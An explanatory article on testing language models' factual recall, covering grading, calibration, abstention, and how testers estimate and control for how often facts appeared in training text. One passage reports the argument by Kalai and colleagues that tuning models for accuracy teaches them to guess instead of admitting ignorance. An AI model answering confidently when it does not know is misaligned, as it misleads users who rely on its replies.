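# Measuring the factual reliability of language models: fact frequency, comparison questions and uncertainty estimates

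## What a factual recall test measures

A factual recall test measures how many facts a language model can supply from memory. The tester asks the model short questions with known answers and reports the share it answers correctly. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Training adjusts the program's parameters, which are its internal numbers. Large models have billions of them, and any fact a model can produce unaided has to come from them.

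Closed-book recall means answering a factual question from the model's parameters alone, without a search engine or a supplied document. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which gave models only the question, when most question-answering systems also received an article containing the answer or could look one up. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 1,000 obscure questions, and the best model at the time answered just over half correctly from memory. With search tools, scores were nearly perfect, so the test no longer measured what the models had stored.

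### How a model picks up facts from text

Training text reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next would have been somewhat more probable. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard formula for the quantity that training tries to make small. For one passage it is

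$$-\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. A probability of 0.9 on the right token adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

Training a model to predict text well also pushes it to store facts, even though nothing in the formula refers to facts. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Tilda Maravec died in 1931", about an invented bridge engineer. A model can predict from grammar and general knowledge that a year follows "in", but it can give 1931 a high probability only if it has retained something about Maravec.

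A model learns a fact in small steps. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about made-up subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the training text of partly trained copies of an open model. They then tracked the probability the model gave to key phrases from those passages. The probability rose immediately each time the model trained on a passage, but the gain shrank as training continued on other text. On this account, a model acquires a fact when the fact appears often enough for the gains to build up faster than they fade.

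Models learn general patterns before individual facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, birthplace and university. The models first learned how common each university or city was across the whole population. Their performance then stayed flat for a while before they began to connect particular people with particular attributes. Zucchet and colleagues tested the models on new wordings of each biography to measure knowledge rather than memorised sentences. The order of learning matters for testing because a model that has learned nothing about Maravec may still have learned when engineers of her kind tended to die, and can produce a believable year from that alone.

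### How an answer comes out

To answer a question, the model repeats the computation it performed in training. It takes the question as the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. That token joins the text and the process starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_t P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, \text{question})$$

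Suppose the model writes "1931" as two tokens, "19" and "31". It might give "19" a probability of 0.98, because the question makes the century obvious, and then give "31" a probability of 0.12. The whole answer then has a probability of about 0.12, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the second token. The software can always choose the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling).

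A model's printed answer doesn't show how probable the alternatives were. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) had BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, complete a sentence giving the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. Converted from logarithms, its leading candidates were Rome and Florence at about 17% each, Naples at 15%, Milan at 9% and Bologna at 8%. The right answer is Florence. BERT's top candidates were all the right kind of answer, a large Italian city, but no single city was clearly ahead. Someone who saw only the word "Rome" couldn't have known that Florence was about equally probable.

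Asking a model the same question several times can show how much its answers vary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

### A test item and its grades

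A standard test item consists of a question and a reference answer. In one item from the set built by Haas and colleagues, the model must give the full birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and the reference answer is June 24, 1896. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) require each item to concern a single fact with one correct answer, and the question to make clear what kind of answer is needed. The answer should be short, but not a yes or no, which a model could guess. The fact should also be stable, or tied to a date, so that the reference answer remains correct. Finally, Wikipedia must state the fact, because they assume that nearly every model has trained on Wikipedia and so has had a chance to learn it.

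A reply can be graded correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, though many tests use only three grades. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test that penalises wrong answers, illustrates the four with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The reply "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but less precise than the question demanded. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value, the reply counts as not attempted. Declining to answer, or admitting ignorance, is called abstention.

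The grader is usually another language model following written instructions, which have to cover many ambiguous cases. Haas and colleagues grade a hedged reply that commits to one candidate on that candidate alone. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's two daughters, a reply of only "Malia" is incorrect, but a reply that gives Malia and admits uncertainty about the other name counts as not attempted. For numbers, Haas and colleagues attach an explicit range to the reference answer. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is accepted; the older grading instructions had marked a reply of 8,333 wrong. Cheng and colleagues add a grade of "unknown" for when the grader cannot tell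 whether a reply matches the reference answer. Because grading instructions differ, two laboratories can run the same questions on the same model and report somewhat different scores.

### Three questions behind one score

Accuracy is the number of correct replies divided by the number of questions. It combines three things a user might want to know: how many facts the model has learned, whether it uses them consistently, and whether it signals when it is likely to be wrong. The example of the invented engineer can help distinguish them.

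In an invented example, a tester asks a model in what year each of two engineers died. The model answers 1931 for Tilda Maravec, which is correct, and 1940 for Jonas Ebbrell, where the reference answer is 1928, so it scores one out of two. This score is only a rough measure of what the model knows. The model might have guessed 1931 by luck, although a lucky guess is much less likely for a year than for a question with only a few plausible answers. The wrong answer about Ebbrell also doesn't prove that the model never stored the date, because a model can store a fact and fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) builds a test on this distinction.

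Consistency can be tested with comparison questions, which ask which of two things has more of some attribute or, in this case, which of two people died first. The model answers that Ebbrell did. This is true, and a test made up of comparison questions would mark it correct, but it contradicts the dates the model has just given, 1931 for Maravec and 1940 for Ebbrell. A model's internal consistency is the share of its comparisons that agree with its own separate answers, and the tester can compute it without reference answers. Such contradictions are possible because a model can answer a comparison without using either date. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models early in training tend to choose whichever name has appeared more often in their training text.

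A test can also record the model's uncertainty estimate, which is any number or phrase taken from the model to indicate how likely its answer is to be wrong. Suppose the tester asks for a percentage and the model gives 90% confidence for both 1931 and 1940. The user then can't tell which date is correct. If the model instead gave 90% for Maravec and 30% for Ebbrell, its accuracy would still be one out of two, but the user would know which date to check. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Two questions are too few to judge it, so testers use hundreds or thousands.

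Declining to answer is a cruder warning that a model is unsure, and plain accuracy doesn't distinguish it from a wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, but the first gets the other 60 wrong, while the second gets 20 wrong and declines 40. Both have an accuracy of 40%. Attempted accuracy, the share of correct answers among the questions a model attempted, is 40% for the first and 67% for the second. Most people would rather rely on the second. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune their models to rank well on accuracy are teaching them to guess, because a guess sometimes earns a point and declining to answer never does.

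### Why the score depends on which facts the tester chose

Writers mention a few things constantly and most things rarely. In the public training text of the OLMo-2 models, Chan and colleagues counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Even Luxembourg is well documented compared with an engineer like Maravec, who might appear in a handful of documents. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the general pattern as a power law, in which a small fraction of facts occur very often and most occur rarely. Researchers call the frequent facts the head and the rest the long tail. Recall depends on fact frequency, the number of times the training text states a given fact, which can be low even when the name is famous. Millions of pages mention China, but very few give the length of one of its minor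 rivers.

This imbalance affects what a model learns. Badhe and colleagues point out that a fact's average influence on the parameters during training is proportional to its share of the text. Rare facts therefore have little influence, and according to Chang and colleagues, the model also has more time to forget them between encounters.

A model's average score on a factual recall test depends on both the model and the test's mix of common and rare facts. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about common facts and 20% of questions about rare ones. It would score 76% on a test with 800 common and 200 rare questions, but 34% on a test with 200 common and 800 rare questions.

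Real tests differ in this way. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) notes that TriviaQA, a widely used set collected from trivia websites, mostly concerns popular subjects. Cheng and colleagues instead started from questions that many users had shown an interest in, picked the least frequent topics, and kept only the questions that five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) had all failed to answer. This keeps the test difficult for longer, but the score doesn't estimate how often a model is right in ordinary use. Some of the selection is accidental. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA, the set they started from, were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

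Nobody can draw a neutral sample of facts, because there is no list of all facts to draw from. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, call this problem availability bias, meaning that fixed question sets cover only what somebody thought to ask. They had models write encyclopedias from memory, following links from one article to the next, and Wikipedia had no coverage of about 43% of the subjects GPT-5-mini came up with. A test built from Wikipedia would not check the model's statements about those subjects, whether they are accurate or invented.

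The first tests of stored facts took little account of frequency when choosing questions. In 2019 Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA (for "language model analysis"), which turned facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and checked how highly a model ranked the missing word. They described LAMA's scores as a lower bound because it allowed only one-token answers and used a single template for each type of fact, so a model that failed on one wording might succeed on another. They also noticed that BERT did better on answers that its training text mentioned more often. Over the next few years, full questions replaced blanks, and then testers began to attach a measure of frequency or popularity to each question. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched the training text and found that TriviaQA's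 questions mostly concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. PopQA covers about 11,000 subjects of varying popularity, and Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, later used it to test models trained on Wikipedia. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorted its questions into popular, middling and rare, so that testers can report accuracy for each group.

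## Estimating how often a fact appeared in training

To control for frequency, a tester would ideally count how often the fact behind each question appears in the training data, in any wording or language. No software can reliably find every such statement among trillions of words, so testers count something simpler and accept some error.

### What to count

Most test questions link a subject to an answer through a relation, for example a film to a person through "directed by". Researchers use "entity" for any named thing, such as a person, film or place. A tester can count mentions of the subject, mentions of the answer, documents that mention both, or sentences that state the fact.

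These counts can differ widely for a single fact. Take an invented example in which Oda Brennick, who is better known as an actor, directed the film *The Salt Ledger*. Suppose 400 documents mention the film, 3,000 mention Brennick and 60 mention both. Only 25 of those 60 might name her as the director. The rest might include, for example, a festival page that lists the film in its programme and Brennick on its jury. A search for her full name would also miss a review that states the fact but gives only her surname. The fact would seem fairly common if we counted only mentions of Brennick, but it may have appeared in the training data only about 25 times.

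The usual compromise is the co-occurrence count, the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 check by Elsahar and colleagues, who found the count a fairly accurate stand-in for statements of the fact itself. Gottesman and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and compared several measures with its accuracy. Co-occurrence tracked accuracy best, ahead of mentions of the subject, mentions of the answer, and the page views of either. The same held for models trained on broader text.

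*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) instead counts sentences that contain both names, although such a sentence may not state the fact. *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024) describes the question set WitQA, which records how often the subject appears together with the relation, such as *The Salt Ledger* with "directed by".

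Training software cuts long documents into sequences of fixed length. If the film's title falls in one sequence and the director's name in the next, the model never processes them together. Merullo and colleagues counted by sequence and by document for one OLMo model, and the sequence counts were roughly 94% of the document counts, so document counts are good enough for most tests. A tester who studies a model partway through training also needs a running total. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* uses one for every saved copy of OLMo-2, adding together the counts for variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States".

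### Searching open training text

Exact counts require the training text, and few developers publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text for its OLMo models, and one version, Dolma, takes up 11 terabytes. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) used counts from Dolma to test whether models recognise a fact more readily in one direction than in the other. Scanning the whole text for 100 entities took 20 hours on 64 processors. With a compressed index called an FM-index, the same job took 20 minutes.

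An FM-index depends on sorting. Suppose the entire text is the word "banana". The indexing program lists every ending of the text in alphabetical order and notes the letter that comes just before each one:

| Row | Ending | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (end of text) | a |
| 2 | a | n |
| 3 | ana | n |
| 4 | anana | b |
| 5 | banana | (start of text) |
| 6 | na | a |
| 7 | nana | a |

To count "ana", the search starts from its last letter and works backwards. Endings that begin with "a" fill rows 2 to 4, so "a" occurs three times. The letters before those endings are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice, and its endings are in rows 6 and 7. The letter before each of them is "a", so "ana" also occurs twice. Each step handles one letter of the search term, so the search time depends mainly on the length of the term and hardly at all on the length of the text. The index does not need to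 store the endings, because the column of preceding letters is enough to rebuild the text. That column also compresses well, since identical letters tend to cluster. The index of Dolma built by He and colleagues takes up 4 terabytes.

A tester may be able to use an existing index instead of building one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of internet text, including the Pile (a widely used open training collection) and three monthly snapshots of the web from early 2025. Their index is 44% of the size of the text and returns counts for short search terms in under half a second. Anyone can query it through a web page or from a program.

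Exact search counts strings of letters, however, and many entities share a string. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or an American football team. One entity can also have many names, and writers often replace the name with "she" or "the team". He and colleagues handled variation in names by searching for every alias (alternative name) listed for an entity in Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and adding up the results. But human graders for *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) judged 20% of a sample of Wikidata names across ten languages to be wrong.

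LMEnt, the resource that Gottesman and colleagues built, labels entities instead of matching strings. It covers English Wikipedia, which they split into 10.5 million chunks, and attaches a Wikidata identifier to each mention. The identifiers come from three sources:

- Hyperlinks, which Wikipedia's editors added by hand. They are the most reliable source, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article.
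- Entity linking, in which a program uses the surrounding text to decide whether "Buffalo" is the city or the team.
- Coreference resolution, in which a program groups phrases that refer to the same thing, so that "the team" and "their" count as mentions of the Buffalo Bills.

To compare LMEnt with string matching, Gottesman and colleagues retrieved chunks for 1,000 entities with each method and had a language model judge up to 100 chunks per entity. LMEnt found more correct chunks than the string methods for 66% to 80% of the entities. Even when the searches returned many chunks, more than 97% of LMEnt's were correct, compared with 84% for a case-sensitive search on the standard name and 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included aliases. Adding aliases made the results worse overall because short ones like "Buffalo" matched many unrelated chunks.

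The comparison is stronger evidence for entity linking than for coreference resolution, since removing coreference resolution hardly changed the results. Gottesman and colleagues think this is because their judge could not tell whom "his" referred to in a chunk that didn't include the name. LMEnt is also small by current standards. Its text has 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.09% of what OLMo-2 trained on, and labelling it still took five days on eight high-end GPUs.

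A model may also recall a fact under one name and fail under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions with different names for the subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, another name Guetta records under. Changes of spelling or punctuation made little difference, while abbreviations such as "NYT" often changed the result.

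Nishida and colleagues then counted how often the open training text mentioned each entity by any of its names, and how often by the name used in the question. When the question used the entity's Wikipedia title, the total across all names predicted accuracy, and the count for the title added almost nothing. When the question used another name, both counts usually helped predict it. The correlations were weak, mostly below 0.2 with the other count held constant. Even so, they suggest that a tester should add up mentions across names, using entity linking to exclude unrelated ones, and also record the count for the question's name if it is unusual.

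A count of zero can mean that the text never mentions the entity or that the linking program missed it. Nishida and colleagues dropped such cases, and only 4,284 of their 30,560 combinations of fact and name remained in the analysis of the Pile. Dropping them removes many of the rarest facts, which are often the most interesting.

The text searched must also be the text the model was trained on. He et al. counted entities in version 1.7 of Dolma but tested OLMo 2 models, whose main training text, according to Nishida et al., was a different collection called OLMo Mix 1124. OLMo 2 was then trained on further text in a second stage, which neither group's counts include.

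### Popularity proxies for closed training text

Outsiders can't search the training text of most commercial models, so they estimate fact frequency with a popularity proxy, a public count used in its place. PopQA (Mallen et al., 2023) helped make Wikipedia page views the standard proxy. It has about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata. According to *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024), each question includes the page views of both its subject and its answer.

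How a tester combines those two numbers can change the ranking of questions. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* uses their ordinary average. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If a subject has 10 views and the answer has a million, the ordinary average is about 500,000, which makes the question look popular, while the geometric mean is about 3,200. The lower figure is more sensible for a question about an obscure person born in a famous city, since text that links the two is probably scarce.

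Another proxy is the number of Wikipedia's language editions that have an article on the entity. This count is easy to obtain and favours internationally known entities, but it is coarse because there are only a few hundred editions. Automated articles also inflate it. The program Lsjbot, for instance, wrote millions of articles for the Swedish and Cebuano editions, mostly on species and places. QRank is a public ranking of Wikidata entries by total page views across the language editions of Wikipedia and its sister projects, which reduces the bias towards English readers.

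*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) lists further options, including incoming links, edits, page length and the number of Wikidata facts that involve the entity. For scientific subjects, a tester can count papers on a topic in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. *KGHaluBench* (2026) merges seven statistics into one relevance score because some predict accuracy better than others.

### How well proxies track real counts

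He et al. directly compared the number of Wikidata facts involving each entity with the number of times Dolma mentions it, using a large subset of Wikidata and a logarithmic scale for both counts. The correlation was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. An entity with many Wikidata entries is therefore only slightly more likely than others to be common in the training text.

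*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) gives examples of entities whose popularity differs depending on the measure. ESPN, Dell Technologies and assembly language each had at least 15 incoming links in its database of facts, yet each occurred only once in its sample of Wikipedia text. Some entities with many page views had few links.

The evidence that page views track how often a fact appeared in training is mostly indirect. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* found that models were more likely to know a fact when the pages for its subject and answer had more visits, as one would expect if views rise with mentions. But page views measure what people look up. *Wikipedia Page View Reflects Web Search Trend* (2015) compared monthly views with web searches for the 1,000 most-viewed keywords and found an average correlation of 0.72. A new film can bring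 many readers to an actor's page in a month without a matching increase in text about the actor, and a small town may appear in thousands of routine documents that hardly anyone reads.

A proxy for frequency can also track recall in one model and seem not to in another. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three popularity groups by their number of Wikidata statements and measured recall, the share of reference facts that a model supplied. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% for the least popular group to 39% for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed between 6% and 8%. Frequency may still have affected Llama 4 Scout, because recall this low leaves little room for a difference between groups to appear.

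A tester can often get a better estimate by using counts from someone else's training text. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (2024) counted entity names in several open collections and tested how well the counts predicted the probability a model gives a name based on the surrounding words. For Qwen3-0.6B, whose training text is not public, the rank correlation was about 0.90 with each of four large collections (the Pile, C4, Dolma and RedPajama). With BookCorpus, a much narrower collection of books, it was 0.51. The task was filling in names rather than answering questions, but the close agreement suggests that large web collections rank entities in similar ways. A tester can also search these collections for the subject and answer together, which page views don't allow.

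### Where proxies go wrong

The most basic problem is that a proxy usually measures how well known an entity is, while the question is about one fact, which may be rare even if the entity is famous.

Shared names cause a different kind of error. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited 557 questions about obscure entities from Wikidata and found some that no one could answer as written, such as "In what year was Putnam founded?" Several places and organisations have that name. The tester may use the page views of one Putnam while the model answers about another, in which case a wrong answer is not evidence about the effect of frequency. Aliases cause the opposite problem. Wikipedia sends readers to the same page whichever name they search for, so the names Jack Back and David Guetta get the same score, although models treat them differently.

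*Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* notes that the most-viewed tenth of entities can vary considerably between languages. English page views may therefore understate how often a Korean television presenter, for example, appeared in a multilingual model's training data. QRank would include her Korean page views, but it could overstate her frequency for a model trained almost entirely on English.

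Public counts also don't reflect how developers process their text. Developers remove duplicate pages, filter out pages they consider poor, and may repeat sources they value. Gottesman and colleagues trained versions of the same model on Wikipedia for between one and six passes, so the same page appeared once in some models' training and six times in others'. Developers can also use one model to reword a page many times as synthetic training text for another, so a page about an engineer like Tilda Maravec, with ten readers a month, could become hundreds of training passages. Outsiders cannot measure the size of these errors for a closed model because they don't have its training text.

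Finally, interest in a subject may rise after the training cutoff, the date at which the model's training text ends. If a local official becomes prime minister the following year, her page views will rise sharply, but the training text will still contain almost nothing about her. *KGHaluBench* adds up views from 2017 to 2025, so for any model with a cutoff before the end of that period, its score includes views from after the cutoff. Using a fixed period before the cutoff avoids this. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* uses the median number of visits during 2020, and the median also limits the effect of a brief surge in attention.

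### Inferring exposure from the model itself

If common facts leave different traces in a model from rare ones, a tester might estimate frequency without any text. Merullo and colleagues tried this with models whose internal numbers are open to inspection. A model represents the words it is processing as lists of numbers called vectors. For some relations, a single simple formula converts the vector for the subject into the vector for the answer:

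$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the subject's vector, $\mathbf{o}$ is the answer's vector, and $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for every subject in that relation. For "plays the instrument", the formula should map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. It worked reliably for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together in the training data an average of about 1,000 times or more for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for GPT-J.

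Merullo and colleagues used this pattern to predict counts. They trained a statistical predictor on OLMo-7B, where the true counts were available, using measures of how well the formula worked. When they applied it to GPT-J, it estimated the number of mentions of the answer to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 31% for always guessing the average and 42% for a predictor that used only GPT-J's accuracy and answer probabilities. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the formula-based predictor scored 49% and the average guess 41%. They judged the formula-based predictor barely better than guessing the average for co-occurrence counts, which testers need most.

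Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The predictor estimated 5,826 times when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, tried the simpler task of telling whether a model had seen a fact at all. He invented biographies with details such as a birth year, a street address and a housemate's name. He then trained Qwen3-0.6B further on 155,844 questions and answers about some of the people, until it correctly answered every question in a sample of 384 from the training data. A separate classifier used the model's internal state at the end of each new question to predict whether the model had been shown all, some or none of the requested information.

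The trained versions of the classifier classified 67% to 69% of 2,000 test questions correctly. The basic version's accuracy was 70% for shown information, 75% for unshown information and 53% for mixtures. Much of this success came from yes-or-no questions, which already contain a proposed answer. On questions that required the model to recall a detail, as factual recall tests do, the basic version was right 47% of the time, compared with 39% for always choosing "shown". Giving the classifier direct access to the model's parameters did not improve its overall accuracy.

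Suslov's result falls far short of a frequency count. The model had seen its training questions five times, shortly before the test and in question form, whereas a rare fact in ordinary training may appear a few times among trillions of tokens. The labels were also imperfect, because details from the excluded biographies could appear in the training questions as false statements for the model to reject. For now, a tester who can't search the training text is better off with a borrowed count or a carefully dated proxy.

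| Situation | Suitable count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open training text, distinctive names | Co-occurrence count from exact search | Misses pronouns and unlisted names |
| Open training text, shared or varied names | Co-occurrence count from entity-linked text | Costly to produce; a zero may be a linking error |
| A model partway through training | Running count up to each saved copy | Requires the order of the training text |
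| Closed training text | Co-occurrence count from a large open web collection | The developer's own filtering and additions are unknown |
| Closed training text, many questions to sort quickly | Page views from before the cutoff, in the relevant languages | Reflects interest in an entity, not mentions of a fact |
| Closed training text, open parameters | Estimate from the model's internal vectors | Rough for single entities and poor for pairs |

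## Comparing models on equally frequent facts

Once every question has a count or a proxy attached, a tester can check whether one model really recalls more than another or just got a favourable mix of questions. The mix alone can decide the ranking. In this invented example, model A is better on common and middling facts, and model B is better on rare ones:

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
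| Common facts | 90% | 85% |
| Middling facts | 60% | 55% |
| Rare facts | 20% | 35% |
| Test with 70% common, 20% middling, 10% rare | 77% | 74% |
| Test with 10% common, 20% middling, 70% rare | 35% | 44% |

Neither model changed between the two tests. A leads by 5 points on common and middling facts and trails by 15 on rare ones, so A scores higher on any test where fewer than a quarter of the questions are about rare facts.

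### Frequency bands and weights

The simplest control is to group facts into bands of similar frequency and report accuracy for each band. *NanoKnow* (2026) used four bands, for answers supported by 1–5, 6–20, 21–50 and more than 50 documents in the web collection FineWeb-Edu. The small open model nanochat was more than twice as accurate in the most frequent band as in the least frequent.

Labels such as "rare" and "high" mean different things in different studies. A fact with 60 supporting documents is in the top band of *NanoKnow*, while Christoph and colleagues counted facts as frequent only at about 1,000 sentences or more. Even the same cutoff means different things in training collections of different size and content. For this reason, *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026), a study of grammar that sorts sentences by word frequency, compares bands only within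 one model and its own training text. A tester should therefore print the counts next to the labels.

Each band also needs enough questions. With 100 questions per band, the 15-point gap on rare facts in the example has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the 5-point gap on common facts has a margin of about 9, so only the gap on rare facts would be convincing. With 1,000 questions per band, the margin for common facts falls to about 3 points. These margins hold if the two models' answers are independent. If both models answer the same questions, the tester can often get a more precise result by looking only at the questions that just one of them answered correctly.

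Readers often want a single number, and the tester can produce one by reweighting the bands to a common mix:

$$\text{score} = \sum_b w_b \cdot \text{accuracy}_b$$

Here $w_b$ is the weight of band $b$, and the weights add up to 1. Using the same weights for every test makes scores comparable even when the tests have different proportions of common and rare facts, as long as the bands have the same boundaries and similar kinds of questions. The comparison still depends on which weights are used. With equal weights, A scores 56.7% and B scores 58.3%. The best weights match the intended use, so if 40% of users' questions concern rare facts, the rare band should get 40% of the weight. Reweighting can't make up for having too few questions in a band. If the rare band has only 20 questions and gets 40% of the weight, luck on those questions can decide the comparison.

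### Matching and curve fitting

Frequency bands are coarse, so in a band that runs from 1 to 100 documents, one test's questions might cluster around 5 and another's around 80. Matching avoids this by pairing questions about facts of nearly the same frequency. Suppose a model does worse on chemistry than on football. To find out whether this is just because chemistry facts are rarer, the tester pairs each chemistry question with a football question that has a similar document count, and drops the questions without a match. The result then applies only to the range of frequencies that both subjects cover.

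The death year of the invented engineer Tilda Maravec might appear in 5 documents in one model's training text and 50 in another's. Asking both models the same question shows which is more useful to someone who wants the answer. To find out which model learns more from the same exposure, the tester has to compare facts that appeared equally often in each model's own text. Even when two collections of training text rank questions in the same order, their counts can differ tenfold. The difference between collections may not matter much if the tester only needs to rank questions from rare to common. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in five training collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

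A fitted curve does away with band boundaries. A common choice is the logistic curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $f$ is the fact's count. The number $a$ sets the general level, and $b$ determines how quickly accuracy rises with frequency. The formula uses the logarithm because ten extra documents may matter a lot for a fact that had ten and hardly at all for one that had 100,000. If some counts are zero, testers usually add 1 to every count first.

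A fitted curve can also hide a difference between models. Suppose the three bands in the example centre on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 documents. A's scores fit a logistic curve exactly, but B's don't. The best-fitting curve for B puts it at about 60% on middling facts, level with A, although B scored 55%. Plotting the band accuracies on top of the curve would show the mismatch.

### Differences that remain at equal frequency

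Equally frequent facts can differ in difficulty. One reason is the relation, since a continent is easier to guess than a year of death. If a test's common questions mostly ask for countries and its rare ones mostly ask for dates, part of the gap between its frequency bands comes from the relations. To account for this, a tester can compare common and rare facts within each relation, or fit a curve with a separate $a$ for each relation.

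Within a relation, one answer may be so common that a model can score well by guessing it. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, found an extreme case in LAMA, the early set of fill-in-the-blank facts. The answer to 72% of its continent questions is Antarctica, because Wikidata lists many small Antarctic islands. A model that always answered "Antarctica" would score 72%. A rough correction is

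$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - g}{1 - g}$$

where $g$ is the score from always giving the commonest answer. For a model with 80% accuracy on these questions, the corrected figure is only 29%. The correction assumes that the model guesses this well whenever it doesn't know, which may not be true.

Wiland and colleagues tried to reduce guessing with a better question set, BEAR, which has 7,731 facts, each with a list of possible answers. To test whether a model knows the capital of Uganda, the software inserts each candidate into the sentence "The capital of Uganda is …" and computes the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence. In their illustration, the logarithms of these probabilities are −6.2 for Kampala, −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. The model gets the point because Kampala, the correct answer, has the highest value.

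Within each relation, every possible answer is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the same one. Wiland and colleagues also kept the number of questions per relation similar and removed subjects whose names give the answer away, such as the Apple Watch in a question about its manufacturer. The method works both for models that only fill in blanks and for those that write text. However, the task is easier than closed-book recall, because a model can rank Kampala above three other capitals without being able to produce the name unaided.

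A count also doesn't measure how varied the training text was. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments with invented facts in which models could answer questions about a fact only if the training text stated it in several wordings. Fifty copies of one sentence may teach a model less than fifty sentences by different writers, although both give a count of 50. The name used in the question also matters, as Nishida and colleagues showed with David Guetta and Jack Back.

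### Questions kept because models failed them

Many test designers discard questions that current models find easy. This changes what the score means, and frequency control can't undo it.

Suppose a designer starts with 1,000 common and 1,000 rare facts and tests them on a model that knows 90% of the common ones and 20% of the rare ones. If the designer keeps only the facts the model gets wrong, 100 common facts and 800 rare ones remain. Those 100 common facts are unusual. Some may have ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer, and others may concern popular misconceptions. A new model's accuracy on them is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on common facts in general, and comparing its accuracy on the remaining common and rare facts will probably understate the effect of frequency.

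OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), is an example. Human annotators wrote each question and looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. They had to replace the question unless at least one of the four answered it incorrectly. GPT-4o scored 38% on the resulting test. Wei and colleagues checked whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models and found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored low, at 29%.

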